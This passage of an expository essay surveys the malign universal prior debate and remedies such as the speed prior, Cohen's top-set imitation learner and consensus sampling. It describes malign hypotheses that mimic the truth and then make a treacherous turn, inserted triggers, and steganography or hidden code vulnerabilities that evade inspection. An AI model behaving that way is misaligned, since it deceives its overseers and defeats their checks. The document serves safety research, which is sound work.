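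Christiano and Cohen also disagree about whether the agents would bother to try. Christiano suggests that they could use fewer resources by trying with a probability of 1 percent, which would lose them about 7 bits of weight. Cohen compares this to wanting shoes that cost 100 dollars and buying them with a probability of 1 percent. The expected cost falls to one dollar, but the chance of getting the shoes falls by the same factor. Christiano answers that influence does not fall in proportion to weight. If the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the correct program, they hold 99.9 percent of the total. Halving their effort would halve their weight, but they would still hold 99.8 percent.

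Cohen's main alternative is a program that makes the anthropic update directly. It would take the universal prior, keep only the sequences that matter to decision-makers, and output one of those. This program would get the same saving from targeting without any agents who might later turn. He put it at 30 bits. For the malign route he estimated:

- 18 bits for agents to emerge
- 18 bits for their universe not to have begun its output
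- 40 bits for them to guess a channel they can control
- 15 bits for them to decide to copy important sequences
- 5 bits for them to carry out a treacherous turn

The total is 96 bits, or 81 after he lowered the third figure to 25 during the discussion. With 81 bits, the direct program would have about $2^{51}$ times the weight of the malign one.

Christiano thinks the numbers overwhelmingly favour malign hypotheses. He thinks any program that searches possible worlds for important predictions has a simpler counterpart that searches for some conspicuous signal, which agents could build deliberately. Cohen first guessed that the lengths of the two searches would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He gave wide ranges for his figures, including 18 to 150 bits for guessing the channel. Neither can measure these quantities, and changing one estimate within its range could outweigh all the others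 combined.

### Can a computable universe see its target?

In the 2024 post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist raised a different problem. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can at most simulate people who use a computable substitute, and it isn't obvious that influencing the real prior would influence the substitute.

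Simulation also has a speed problem. Suppose the agents simulate a universe containing a predictor, and that predictor runs many programs, including the one for the agents' own universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, because computation also goes to irrelevant galaxies and other programs. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the point where the predictor reads their output, the corresponding moment in their own history has long passed, so they can no longer change what the predictor reads.

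A practical predictor would also favour programs that give answers quickly. The agents' universe is simple but extremely slow to run, so such a predictor would give it little weight. nostalgebraist thinks the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and have no influence over the practical predictors they can reason about.

One commenter replied that the agents might work out roughly how a predictor behaves without simulating every layer. Similarly, an adviser competing with nine others to influence a government can guess how officials choose whom to trust without building a copy of the government, and a chess program can plan well even if it treats the deepest moves in its search as random.

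For nostalgebraist, the dispute then depends on whether small errors stay small. A tiny correction has only a tiny effect in some physical problems but changes the whole outcome in others, as when the thin layer of air next to a wing determines the forces on it. He suspects that predictors nested inside predictors resemble the second kind, because each approximation contains a coarser one and the errors might build up from one level to the next. The commenter agreed that this was the crux but expected, without much confidence, that the errors would be manageable. None of the participants had a formal model that could settle the question.

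Agents capable of manipulating the prior may have no reason to do so. Nostalgebraist points out that if everyone in these universes reasons alike, choosing to manipulate others amounts to choosing to be manipulated, so nobody would do it and the prior would be safe to use. Christiano similarly concedes that if only a small fraction of agents think their choices can affect a prior that somebody else merely reasons about, the malign weight shrinks accordingly, and that if none do, "the whole argument breaks down". He calls the agents' motivation his main uncertainty.

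### Why a predictor might believe in simulators

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks the problem goes well beyond Solomonoff induction. In a review of Xu's essay, she imagines a highly intelligent being that wizards summon into their world with no memories. The being soon works out the laws of nature, but they don't explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The hypothesis that it is in a simulation does, since simulators would concentrate on whoever makes the important decisions. The being concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to do what they want.

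Kosoy calls this weakness cartesianism. A cartesian system's hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, so each needs bridge rules (the pointers in the accounting above), which say how a physical world gives rise to that stream. She argues that malign hypotheses outweigh the others because they have simpler bridge rules. Any cartesian system that prefers simple explanations and can reason well enough about other universes would be vulnerable, including one built on neural networks.

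A commenter doubted that an abstract argument about simulators would outweigh more concrete motives, and suggested that an AI could stop and ask for guidance whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that a system that stopped for every small conflict would always be stopped, and that if it tolerated some conflict, the malign hypotheses would still win because they would have astronomically more weight.

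Wyeth had thought that if Solomonoff induction gave serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, then we should too, so there was no attack to worry about. Kosoy was among the people who helped change his mind, but the explanation he eventually found convincing came mainly from Sam Eisenstat, another researcher. We know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, but Solomonoff induction's prior doesn't include that assumption. Under the prior, observations could just as well come from the inside of a star. Specifying that they come from a robot or a brain takes bits, and a hypothesis about simulators who are interested only in decision-makers doesn't need most of those bits.

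Wyeth then asks whether pointing to our planet and its predictor takes more bits than specifying the physics of the simulators' universe. He isn't sure, but thinks the pointer can't take many more, since that physics gives rise to a universe full of intelligent life. In such a universe, "intelligence" takes few bits to specify, which makes our planet easier to pick out.

He still thinks the simulators face many obstacles. Their universe has to be simple, and intelligence has to evolve in it, because a program that specified intelligence directly could use the same code to point at us. Evolution has to happen fairly early, since pointing to a very late time may take many bits. (Xu answers that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.) The inhabitants need a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They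 may also have to coordinate with rival simulators whom they can't easily model. Our own universe should preferably be simple too, and the predictor in it has to be able to reason about the simulators.

Wyeth concludes that the simulators' hypothesis does not start far ahead of the alternatives and loses weight as decisive moments pass without an intervention. Wei Dai had argued that it need not lose any, because the simulators could abandon a simulation once they had intervened in it and start another that matched our undisturbed history so far. But restarting only replaces the hypotheses that have failed. A predictor can still learn that interventions are rare, which is what Wyeth's argument relies on.

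### The simpler simulation argument

Others have asked whether the argument needs the universal prior. The index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists a 2024 post by David Matolcsi titled *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. A comment on Wyeth's post describes an argument that works without the prior. Suppose you come to believe that 99.9 percent of the beings in exactly your situation are in simulations whose operators reward obedience. You then have an ordinary reason to obey, however you arrived at the belief.

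Wyeth replies that experience corrects such beliefs, since a promised reward either arrives or doesn't. The commenter points out that the correction may come too late if the operators ask for something irreversible, such as handing over power. Another critic argues that a simulation could contain anything, so we can't infer what its operators want from the idea that we are in one. Wyeth accepts that their wishes might be hard to predict, but thinks different simulators could still share some aims.

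Simulators can distort a predictor's forecast even if a sensible agent would refuse to give in to them. The person using the forecast may see only a warning that most of the available actions lead to disaster, with nothing to show that it comes from a hypothesis about simulators.

Some people accept the argument but think it matters little. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Christiano himself wrote, in the discussion of Xu's essay, that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because a predictor that runs hypotheses much smarter than itself wastes computing power, which designers would want to avoid anyway. Kosoy disagreed, because a predictor can work out what the attackers would do without running them, as Christiano's readers do.

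### Adding a trigger to a good hypothesis

Demski describes a way malign hypotheses could arise without involving another universe. Inserting a fairly short piece of code might turn any good hypothesis into a malign one by changing its output when some condition is met. If this is possible, every good hypothesis has malign variants that are only slightly longer, and a preference for short programs can't be relied on to give them much less weight.

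Inserting triggers into a good program can't by itself give malign hypotheses most of the weight while that program hasn't been ruled out. Christiano's route doesn't have this limit. Suppose the code for watching and switching takes $c$ bits, and the description of a particular trigger and response takes $t$ more. The altered program then has $2^{-(c+t)}$ times the weight of the original. There are many possible triggers, but their descriptions must be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell where each one ends, and this means the numbers $2^{-t}$ add up to at most 1. All the altered versions together therefore have at most $2^{-c}$ times the original's weight, which is less than a tenth of a percent if $c$ is 10 bits.

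Demski's worry doesn't require malign hypotheses to hold most of the weight, though, because a single well-timed error could be enough. He also doubts that a malign program with real goals must be much longer than a harmless one. A program that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, so it might reuse that code for goals of its own.

### Repairing the prior

Since Solomonoff induction lets programs run for free, an obvious repair is to charge them for time. The speed prior does this by ranking a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps according to

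$$\ell+\log_2 t,$$

so that doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit. A program that had to simulate a civilization for $10^{60}$ steps would lose about 199 bits. A correct program that simulated our whole universe would pay a similar charge, so, as with a fixed time limit, the real contest would be among programs that take shortcuts.

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017), the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argues that malign programs could take shortcuts too. A program could reason abstractly about whether aliens control Earth, without simulating the aliens. A commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate them to know what they would output. That would be true if the program needed their exact output, but a general idea of what they want might be enough to distort a prediction.

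Time penalties do even less against an inserted trigger. Demski gives the example of a malign program that waits until it has cracked a particular password. If its computation per step is limited, it can spread the work over many steps, and a traffic control system that runs for years would give it plenty of time. He adds that the human brain does a roughly constant amount of processing for each thing a person says or does, so a limit loose enough to allow humanlike prediction would also allow humanlike scheming. Some researchers think time limits make matters worse, because a program with goals may be better at managing scarce time. Demski thinks there is too little evidence to tell whether they do.

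As another repair, Xu considers choosing the programming language behind the prior according to very precise historical data. Simulators who could not reconstruct those data would not know which version of the prior to target, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that he thinks they save by choosing favourable versions. This repair assumes that simulating detailed history takes a lot of computation everywhere, and that simulators in different universes do not cooperate to cover all the versions between them.

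One could also give the correct hypothesis the same advantage as the malign one. If the prior were conditioned from the start on somebody using it for a decision, the correct program would no longer need to encode that information. In the invented example, if this shortened the correct program by 30 bits, from 220 to 190, the malign share would drop from 97 percent to about one in 34 million.

Taylor warns that aliens could respond by building large numbers of real predictors and feeding them our data. They could even fill real planets with people like us, as zoos, and use nanobots to change what those people say. Aliens would then control most predictors with our observations. A designer might try to give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but that requires knowing which parts of the universe matter before the predictor has learned anything. Aliens could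 exploit any mistake by giving their zoos control of regions the designer had overvalued. Both Taylor and Christiano were pessimistic about getting the weights right.

In a comment on Taylor's post, Kosoy proposes penalizing the complexity of the links between physics and observations separately and much less heavily. The predictor could have a short way to refer to its own source code, so that a hypothesis could encode "find the place where this code is running" in a few bits. It might also get models of physics and bridge rules without the usual penalty for length. She has since developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the world as a whole and need no bridge rules. In the discussion of Xu's essay, she says that this removes malign hypotheses' astronomical lead over the true one but does not eliminate them.

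Christiano agreed that removing the bridge rules would take away one of the malign hypotheses' advantages, but he thought they would keep the one they get from targeting important decisions. If malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, he wrote, a method that acts only when it is confident enough will no longer help, so the correct hypothesis has to come within about 30 bits of them. He did not think removing the bridge rules would bring it that close.

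## The case for requiring the leading hypotheses to agree

If a malign hypothesis has a million times the weight of the correct one, a mixture predictor and a single-best predictor will both follow it when it errs. A consensus predictor can still avoid the error if the correct hypothesis has enough weight to be in the top set, and the designer sets that threshold. Christiano requires the correct hypothesis to come within about 30 bits of the malign ones, which corresponds to a cut-off of about one part in a billion.

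### Learners that answer only when their hypotheses agree

The idea of requiring hypotheses to agree is older than the worry about malign hypotheses. In 1977 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described an algorithm that keeps every hypothesis that is consistent with the data so far and discards the rest. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) treats this as a simplified form of Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis is either possible or impossible. The algorithm can give a single answer only if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it.

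Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, study a learner that answers only when all the hypotheses consistent with its training data agree. They prove that it never gives a wrong answer if its hypotheses include the correct one and the training data contain no mistakes. Under these conditions it never discards the correct hypothesis, so any answer the remaining hypotheses agree on is correct. This holds even if an adversary chooses the questions. No learner with the same hypotheses could safely answer more questions, because when the remaining hypotheses disagree, any of their answers might be right.

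Khani and colleagues tested the rule on translating English questions into database queries. From translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the learner can work out "area of Ohio", because every way of matching words to query terms that fits the three examples gives the same result for the fourth. Infinitely many matchings may fit, but the learner has to compare only two, picked at random so that, with probability 1, they differ on any question where any of the fitting matchings differ. On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, every full query the system produced was correct, but it produced one for only 59 percent of the questions.

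*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a framework for learners that can ask for help and keep learning while people use them. Jessica Taylor presents it as a game in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda. On each round, the learner sees a new input, such as a picture, and estimates the probability that a person would label it a cat. If the estimate is off by more than a set margin, the learner loses. It can instead answer "ambiguous", and then it sees the person's label. The aim is never to lose and to answer "ambiguous" only a limited number of times. For simple classes of hypotheses, the learner can do this by giving an estimate only when all the hypotheses that have done well so far roughly agree.

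Requiring a learner to be certain can make it abstain many times to avoid a single mistake. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) considers a rule that marks exactly one of $2^n$ possible inputs as positive. A learner that must be certain may abstain $2^n-1$ times, which is more than a million if $n$ is 20. A learner that can guess may answer "negative" until it is wrong, and it will be wrong only once.

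Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made the idea part of an AI safety agenda in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They call the problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means recognizing when the training data don't settle the answer. Their illustration is an old story about a neural network that was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day. The hypotheses "type of tank" and "brightness" fit such data equally well. A learner that kept both would ask for help as soon as it saw an American tank in sunshine.

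Taylor and colleagues consider low average error insufficient and want guarantees that the system will make no significant mistakes after a certain period. They note that the framework of Li and colleagues can give such guarantees, but only if one of the hypotheses is correct, and that efficient methods exist only for simple classes of hypotheses.

People are also not fully predictable. Discarding a hypothesis after one failure works only when there are definite right answers, and a person will sometimes do things to which even a perfect model of that person assigns low probability. A learner that imitates people therefore needs to lower each hypothesis's weight gradually and have a rule for when a weight is too low to matter.

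### The top-set algorithm

Cohen and colleagues designed their imitation learner for an unpredictable demonstrator and a world that never restarts. They observe that earlier formal work on imitation learning assumed repeated fresh starts, like a driving system that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues first released the work in 2021 and published the journal version in 2022. At each step, their learner does the following:

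1. It updates the weights of its hypotheses by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose. The learner's own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator, so they change nothing.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and forms the top set. If $w_n$ is the weight of the hypothesis in $n$th place and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designer sets, that hypothesis belongs to the top set when
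$$w_n\ \ge\ \alpha\,(w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_n).$$
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to it, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability, which is
$$\theta=1-\sum_a\ \min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}}\pi(a).$$
The demonstrator then chooses the action, which the learner uses for its next update.

For example, suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The third has about 8 percent of the combined weight of the first three, so it is in the top set. The fourth has 2 percent of the total, so it isn't. The leading hypothesis always qualifies, and the top set never has more than $1/\alpha$ members.

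The truth is the hypothesis that matches the demonstrator. While the truth is in the top set, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives an action can't be higher than the probability the truth gives it. The learner therefore never takes an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would, and it never takes one by itself that the demonstrator would never take.

Queries can still raise the total chance of an action somewhat. If the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, the chance that either the learner or the demonstrator takes it is at most $(1+\theta)\,q(a)$, so queries can at most double the action's probability at any one step. Suppose the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions, and a malign hypothesis in the top set puts all its probability on the first. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.5 and otherwise queries, which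 brings the total chance of the first action to 0.75. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen says a malign hypothesis can keep some influence while the true hypothesis can block it, by nudging toward something the demonstrator might have done anyway.

### Why the truth rarely drops out

All of this depends on the truth staying in the top set. Theorem 2 of the paper gives the chance that it does. If the truth has prior weight $w$, it stays in the top set for all time with probability at least

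$$1-\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

With $\alpha$ at a thousandth of $w$, that is at least 99.9 percent.

The proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, which rises when the truth loses ground. Write $v$ for the truth's posterior weight before a query and $\xi(a)$ for the average probability that all the hypotheses give to action $a$, using their posterior weights. If the demonstrator chooses $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies $1/v$ by $\xi(a)/q(a)$. Since the demonstrator chooses $a$ with probability $q(a)$, the expected new value is

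$$\sum_{a\,:\,q(a)>0} q(a)\cdot\frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{\xi(a)}{q(a)}\ =\ \frac{1}{v}\sum_{a\,:\,q(a)>0}\xi(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{v}.$$

So the inverse weight does not rise in expectation. At steps without a query, it doesn't change at all.

A small example shows how the gains and losses balance. The truth and one rival each have weight 0.5, so the inverse of the truth's weight is 2. The truth gives action A a probability of 0.8 and action B a probability of 0.2, while the rival gives each 0.5. If the demonstrator chooses A, the truth's weight rises to 0.615 and its inverse falls to 1.625. If the demonstrator chooses B, the weight falls to 0.286 and the inverse rises to 3.5. The expected inverse under the truth is 0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2, the same as before the action.

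The last step uses a standard result. If a nonnegative quantity never rises in expectation, the chance that it ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. For example, a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever holding 1,000 dollars, whatever the betting strategy. The truth's inverse weight starts at $1/w$. For the truth's weight to fall to $\alpha$, the inverse must grow to $1/\alpha$, which is $w/\alpha$ times its starting value, so the chance of this is at most $\alpha/w$. As long as the truth's weight is above $\alpha$, the truth is in the top set, because the weights on the right-hand side of the membership rule can't add up to more than 1.

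The proof assumes nothing about how many malign hypotheses there are or how intelligently they predict. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined a group of deceptive hypotheses that match the truth's predictions until they have enough weight to displace it from the top set, and then all make the same error. Cohen replied that this was hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the truth's inverse weight. Matching the truth's predictions leaves relative weights unchanged, and a rival gains on the truth only when it gives a higher probability to what the demonstrator actually does. Since the demonstrator acts according to the truth, a rival can do this only by luck. The danger is therefore mostly that malign hypotheses start with so much weight that the truth was never in the top set.

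### A malign hypothesis with 1,024 times the weight

Suppose again that a malign program is ten bits shorter than the truth. The demonstrator is a system administrator, and the data have ruled out every other hypothesis. The truth has 1/1025 of the weight and the malign hypothesis has the rest. They have agreed on every action so far, but at step $T$ the truth gives probability 1 to the administrator keeping the backups, and the malign hypothesis gives probability 1 to the administrator deleting them.

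| Predictor | Chance that it deletes the backups | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, sampling its output | 99.9% | None |
| Single-best | 100% | None |
| Consensus, $\alpha=0.0001$ | None | 100% |
| Consensus, $\alpha=0.01$ | 100% | None |

The truth has about 0.00098 of the weight, which is enough to put it in the top set when $\alpha$ is 0.0001. For each of the two actions, one hypothesis in the top set gives a probability of zero, so the learner takes neither and queries the administrator. The administrator keeps the backups, and the malign hypothesis's weight drops to zero. Cohen points out in the same discussion that one query is enough to stop a single malign hypothesis, however much it outweighs the truth. Many malign hypotheses that err at different steps could force far more queries.

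With $\alpha$ at 0.01, only the malign hypothesis is in the top set. No other hypothesis can disagree with it, so the learner deletes the backups without querying the demonstrator. The learner also can't recover, because it updates only on the demonstrator's actions and never queries for them while the top set contains a single hypothesis. The malign hypothesis therefore keeps its weight and stays in control. A Solomonoff predictor that saw the right answer afterwards would drop the malign hypothesis after one error. A designer could add a small chance of a query at every step, which would probably expose the malign hypothesis eventually if it kept making errors, but perhaps not before it had done serious damage.

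These outcomes fit Theorem 2. If the truth's prior weight $w$ is 1/1025, an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 guarantees that the truth stays in the top set with a probability of about 90 percent. In this example it can't fall out before $T$, because the two hypotheses agree until then. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, $\alpha/w$ is greater than 10 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The designer must also keep $\alpha$ fixed. Cohen mentions that a malign hypothesis might keep predicting accurately under a low $\alpha$ in case the operators tire of queries and raise it. In this example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 at any time before $T$ would remove the truth from the top set without visibly changing the learner's behaviour.

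### What "supermajority" means here

The rule within the top set is unanimity, although Cohen's phrase "a supermajority of malign world-models" suggests a vote. A hypothesis's weight determines only whether it enters the set. Within the set, a hypothesis with 0.1 percent of the weight can block an action as effectively as one with 99.9 percent.

Keeping the truth out of the top set does require a kind of majority by weight. The hypotheses ranked above the truth need a combined weight of more than $1/\alpha-1$ times its own, which is 99 times when $\alpha$ is 0.01 and 9,999 times when $\alpha$ is 0.0001. If all of those hypotheses are malign, they need more than 99 or 99.99 percent, respectively, of the total weight of themselves and the truth. A single hypothesis can hold all of the malign weight, as in the backup example.

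The other half of Cohen's phrase, that the malign models must be "aligned with each other", applies only when the top set contains several of them and no sound hypothesis. Each can then block the others, so a harmful action is possible only if all of them give it some probability at the same step. A single malign hypothesis in the top set has no others to coordinate with. Safety therefore depends on whether a sound hypothesis remains in the top set.

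A different proposal in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is closer to a real vote. It covers hypotheses that make definite predictions of 0 or 1 and assumes the designer knows an upper limit $\varepsilon$ on the combined prior weight of all the malign ones. The predictor adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side. It gives a side's answer if that side leads by more than $\varepsilon$ or if no surviving hypothesis disagrees, and otherwise it queries. When one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$, the same answer would have won without the malign hypotheses. This rule needs an estimate of the total malign weight, whereas the top-set rule needs an estimate of the truth's weight. Both rules need weights on the hypotheses, which an ensemble of separately trained neural networks doesn't supply, so protecting such an ensemble takes a different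 rule.

### What the other theorems guarantee

A learner that always queried would be perfectly safe and useless. Theorem 1 shows that this one eventually stops asking very often. Let $|A|$ be the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of a query at step $t$. Then

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\ \le\ s,\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

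The expected number of steps with a query probability of at least 10 percent is therefore at most $1{,}000\,s$. But the theorem does not limit the total number of queries. If the probability of a query at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt t$, the cubes of these probabilities would sum to less than 3, but the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 after a million steps and keep growing.

The cube of $\theta_t$ comes from the learner's limited evidence. Bayesian reasoning bounds the total squared disagreement between the leading hypotheses and the truth, but only on the demonstrator's actions that the learner observes. It observes one with probability $\theta_t$, which adds a third factor of $\theta_t$. The factor $1/\alpha^3$ arises because the proof bounds the errors of weighted averages of hypotheses. Converting this to a bound on the squared error of one member, which may have as little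 as a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight in the average, adds a factor of $1/\alpha^2$. Summing the errors of as many as $1/\alpha$ members contributes the remaining factor of $1/\alpha$.

The remaining theorems compare the learner with its demonstrator when the truth is always in the top set. In Theorem 3, the gap between them at each step is the difference between the demonstrator's probability of taking an action and the learner's probability of taking it unaided, summed over all actions. The expected sum of the cubed gaps over all steps is at most $s/(1-\alpha/w)$, so the learner's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's.

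Theorem 4 is about whole histories of actions and consequences. It assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the history with the learner in charge and the history with the demonstrator in charge is then at most

$$\frac{s^{1/3}\,t^{2/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}-\ln\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right)$$

after $t$ steps. This can grow forever, but it shrinks toward zero as an average per step.

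Theorem 5, under the same assumption, is the one aimed at catastrophes. Suppose that some bad event would happen within $t$ steps with probability $p$ if the demonstrator were in charge. The proof shows that with the learner in charge, the probability that the event happens while the truth stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\,W(x)^3},\qquad x=\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}},$$

where $W(x)$ is the number that satisfies $W e^{W}=x$. As $p$ approaches zero, this limit does too. Unlike Hutter's loss bound for Solomonoff induction, Theorem 5 does not assume a worst possible outcome. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters because people tend to keep the worst outcomes very unlikely, so moving an event from one in a billion to one in a hundred is much more serious than moving it from one percent to two.

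However, the limit falls very slowly, because $W$ grows only about as fast as a logarithm. $W$ grows this slowly because the small increases allowed at each step can multiply. An event that needs 20 unlikely actions in a row could become about a million times more likely if the chance of each one doubled. The protection is much stronger for events that the demonstrator would never cause. Doubling a probability of zero leaves it at zero, so the learner never causes these events while the truth is in the top set.

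### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the agent makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which the agent knows by intuition. The learner has to discover these twelve probabilities, so it has $3^{12}$ hypotheses, about half a million. A client quits if the recommendations become evidence for the wrong probabilities at odds of more than 100 to 1. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without one.

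The researchers set $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$ and ran the learner 20 times for 32,768 steps each. No client ever quit. The learner made 486.75 queries per run on average, plus or minus 52.63, which is about 1.5 percent of steps. But in an average of five steps out of eight, no client wants anything and all the hypotheses agree on doing nothing, so the learner made queries for about 4 percent of the actual recommendations.

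One run shows how cautious the rule is. At step 1,000, the leading hypothesis gave a probability of 0.222 to one combination of features for the second client. Another hypothesis, with about a four-millionth of the leader's weight, gave it 0.111. Because $\alpha$ was so low, that hypothesis was still in the top set, so the learner would choose the combination on its own with a probability of only 0.111.

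The limits from Theorems 1 and 5 are far from these results. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$. The sum of cubed query probabilities can't be larger than the expected number of queries, so it averaged at most about 487 over these runs, and Theorem 1's limit is more than $10^{47}$ times too high. Over 32,768 steps, Theorem 5's limit is below 100 percent only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has more than $10^{19}$ zeros right after the decimal point. Theorem 2 is still useful here, since it limits the chance that the truth ever leaves the top set to about five in a billion.

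A rough calculation explains why the learner needed so few queries. Suppose the true probability of a feature is 2/3 and a rival hypothesis puts it at 1/3. Each time the agent makes a choice, the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights changes by a factor of two, in favour of the true one two times out of three. The true hypothesis gains a third of a bit per query on average. The rival leaves the top set when it is about 46.5 bits behind, since $2^{46.5}$ is roughly $10^{14}$. This takes about 140 queries per client, or 420 for all three, which is close to the observed number. In this setting the number of queries grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, while the theorem allows it to grow with the cube of $1/\alpha$.

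But none of the half million hypotheses is malign. Each uses the same probabilities throughout, so evidence against a wrong one keeps accumulating. The experiment shows that the algorithm can be efficient when the other hypotheses are merely mistaken, but it doesn't test a hypothesis that copies the agent for 30,000 steps and then outputs a disastrous action.

Choosing $\alpha$ for a real system would also be difficult. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below the truth's prior weight, $w$, but they have no general method for estimating that weight. Because $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the limit on queries grows at least as fast as the fourth power of $1/w$, which they call a weakness. They suspect better bounds may exist.

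They also suggest a partial remedy: the learner could begin with a long run of queries, and the designer could treat the weights at the end of that run as the prior. If half of the hypotheses, by weight, turn out wrong at each step, the weight of the true hypothesis nearly doubles each time, and the designer can soon use a much higher $\alpha$. This works well against hypotheses that are wrong in ordinary ways, but not against those that match the demonstrator throughout the initial run.

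## The case for limiting each model's influence in a fixed ensemble

Separately trained language models don't come with the weights that the top-set rule needs. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead assumes that some number $s$ of $k$ given models are safe, without specifying which. The others may behave in any way.

The main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a vulnerability hidden in working code or a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture (steganography). Some hidden messages are provably undetectable, even for a superintelligent inspector. But with many generative models, it is easy to calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular output, which nobody can do for a human artist's drawing of a cat. A language model gives a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and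 multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. If one model produces a response that a second model was just as likely to produce, using that response is about as safe as using the second model.

### Averages and medians

Suppose two of three models are safe and the third always gives a harmful answer. An equal mixture, which picks a model at random for each response, will be harmful at least a third of the time. In the table below, answers A and B are harmless and X is harmful.

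| Answer | Model 1 (safe) | Model 2 (safe) | Model 3 (unsafe) | Equal mixture | Median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 39.9% | 0% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| B | 39.9% | 60% | 0% | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| X | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 33.4% | 0.1% |

The median rule takes the middle of the three probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Model 3 can't raise the middle value for X above 0.1 percent, however much probability it gives X. In general, if a majority of the models are safe, the median for any answer lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give it.

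How well this works depends on the overlap of the safe models, which is the total probability they assign in common to the same outputs. For a set $S$ of safe models,

$$\Delta(S)=\sum_y \min_{i\in S}p_i(y),$$

where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to response $y$. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of about 80 percent. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set $U$ of unsafe responses,

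$$p_{\text{median}}(U)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\Delta(S)}\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U).$$

Rescaling introduces the division by the overlap, which can ruin the guarantee. Suppose two safe models each give a harmful response X a probability of 0.1 percent, while model 1 gives 99.9 percent to a harmless response A and model 2 gives 99.9 percent to a different harmless response B. The medians for A and B are zero, so rescaling raises X from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, and the combined rule always gives the harmful response. There is also no known efficient way to sample from the median distribution when the responses are whole texts.

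### Consensus sampling step by step

Consensus sampling avoids both problems by abstaining instead of rescaling. The designer chooses $s$ and a maximum number of attempts, $R$. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the $k$ models at random and draws a response $y$ from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$ and sorts these from lowest to highest, as $p_{(1)}(y),\ldots,p_{(k)}(y)$.
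3. It returns $y$ with probability
$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)},$$
which is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$.
4. If it rejects $y$, it starts again. After $R$ rejections it abstains.

With the models in the table and $s=2$, the two lowest probabilities for A are 0 and 39.9 percent, which average about 20 percent. The average of all three is 33.3 percent. The algorithm divides the first average by the second, so it accepts A about 60 percent of the time. For X, the averages are 0.1 and 33.4 percent, so it accepts X only 0.3 percent of the time. With ten attempts, it gives the harmful answer to 0.25 percent of prompts and abstains on 0.6 percent.

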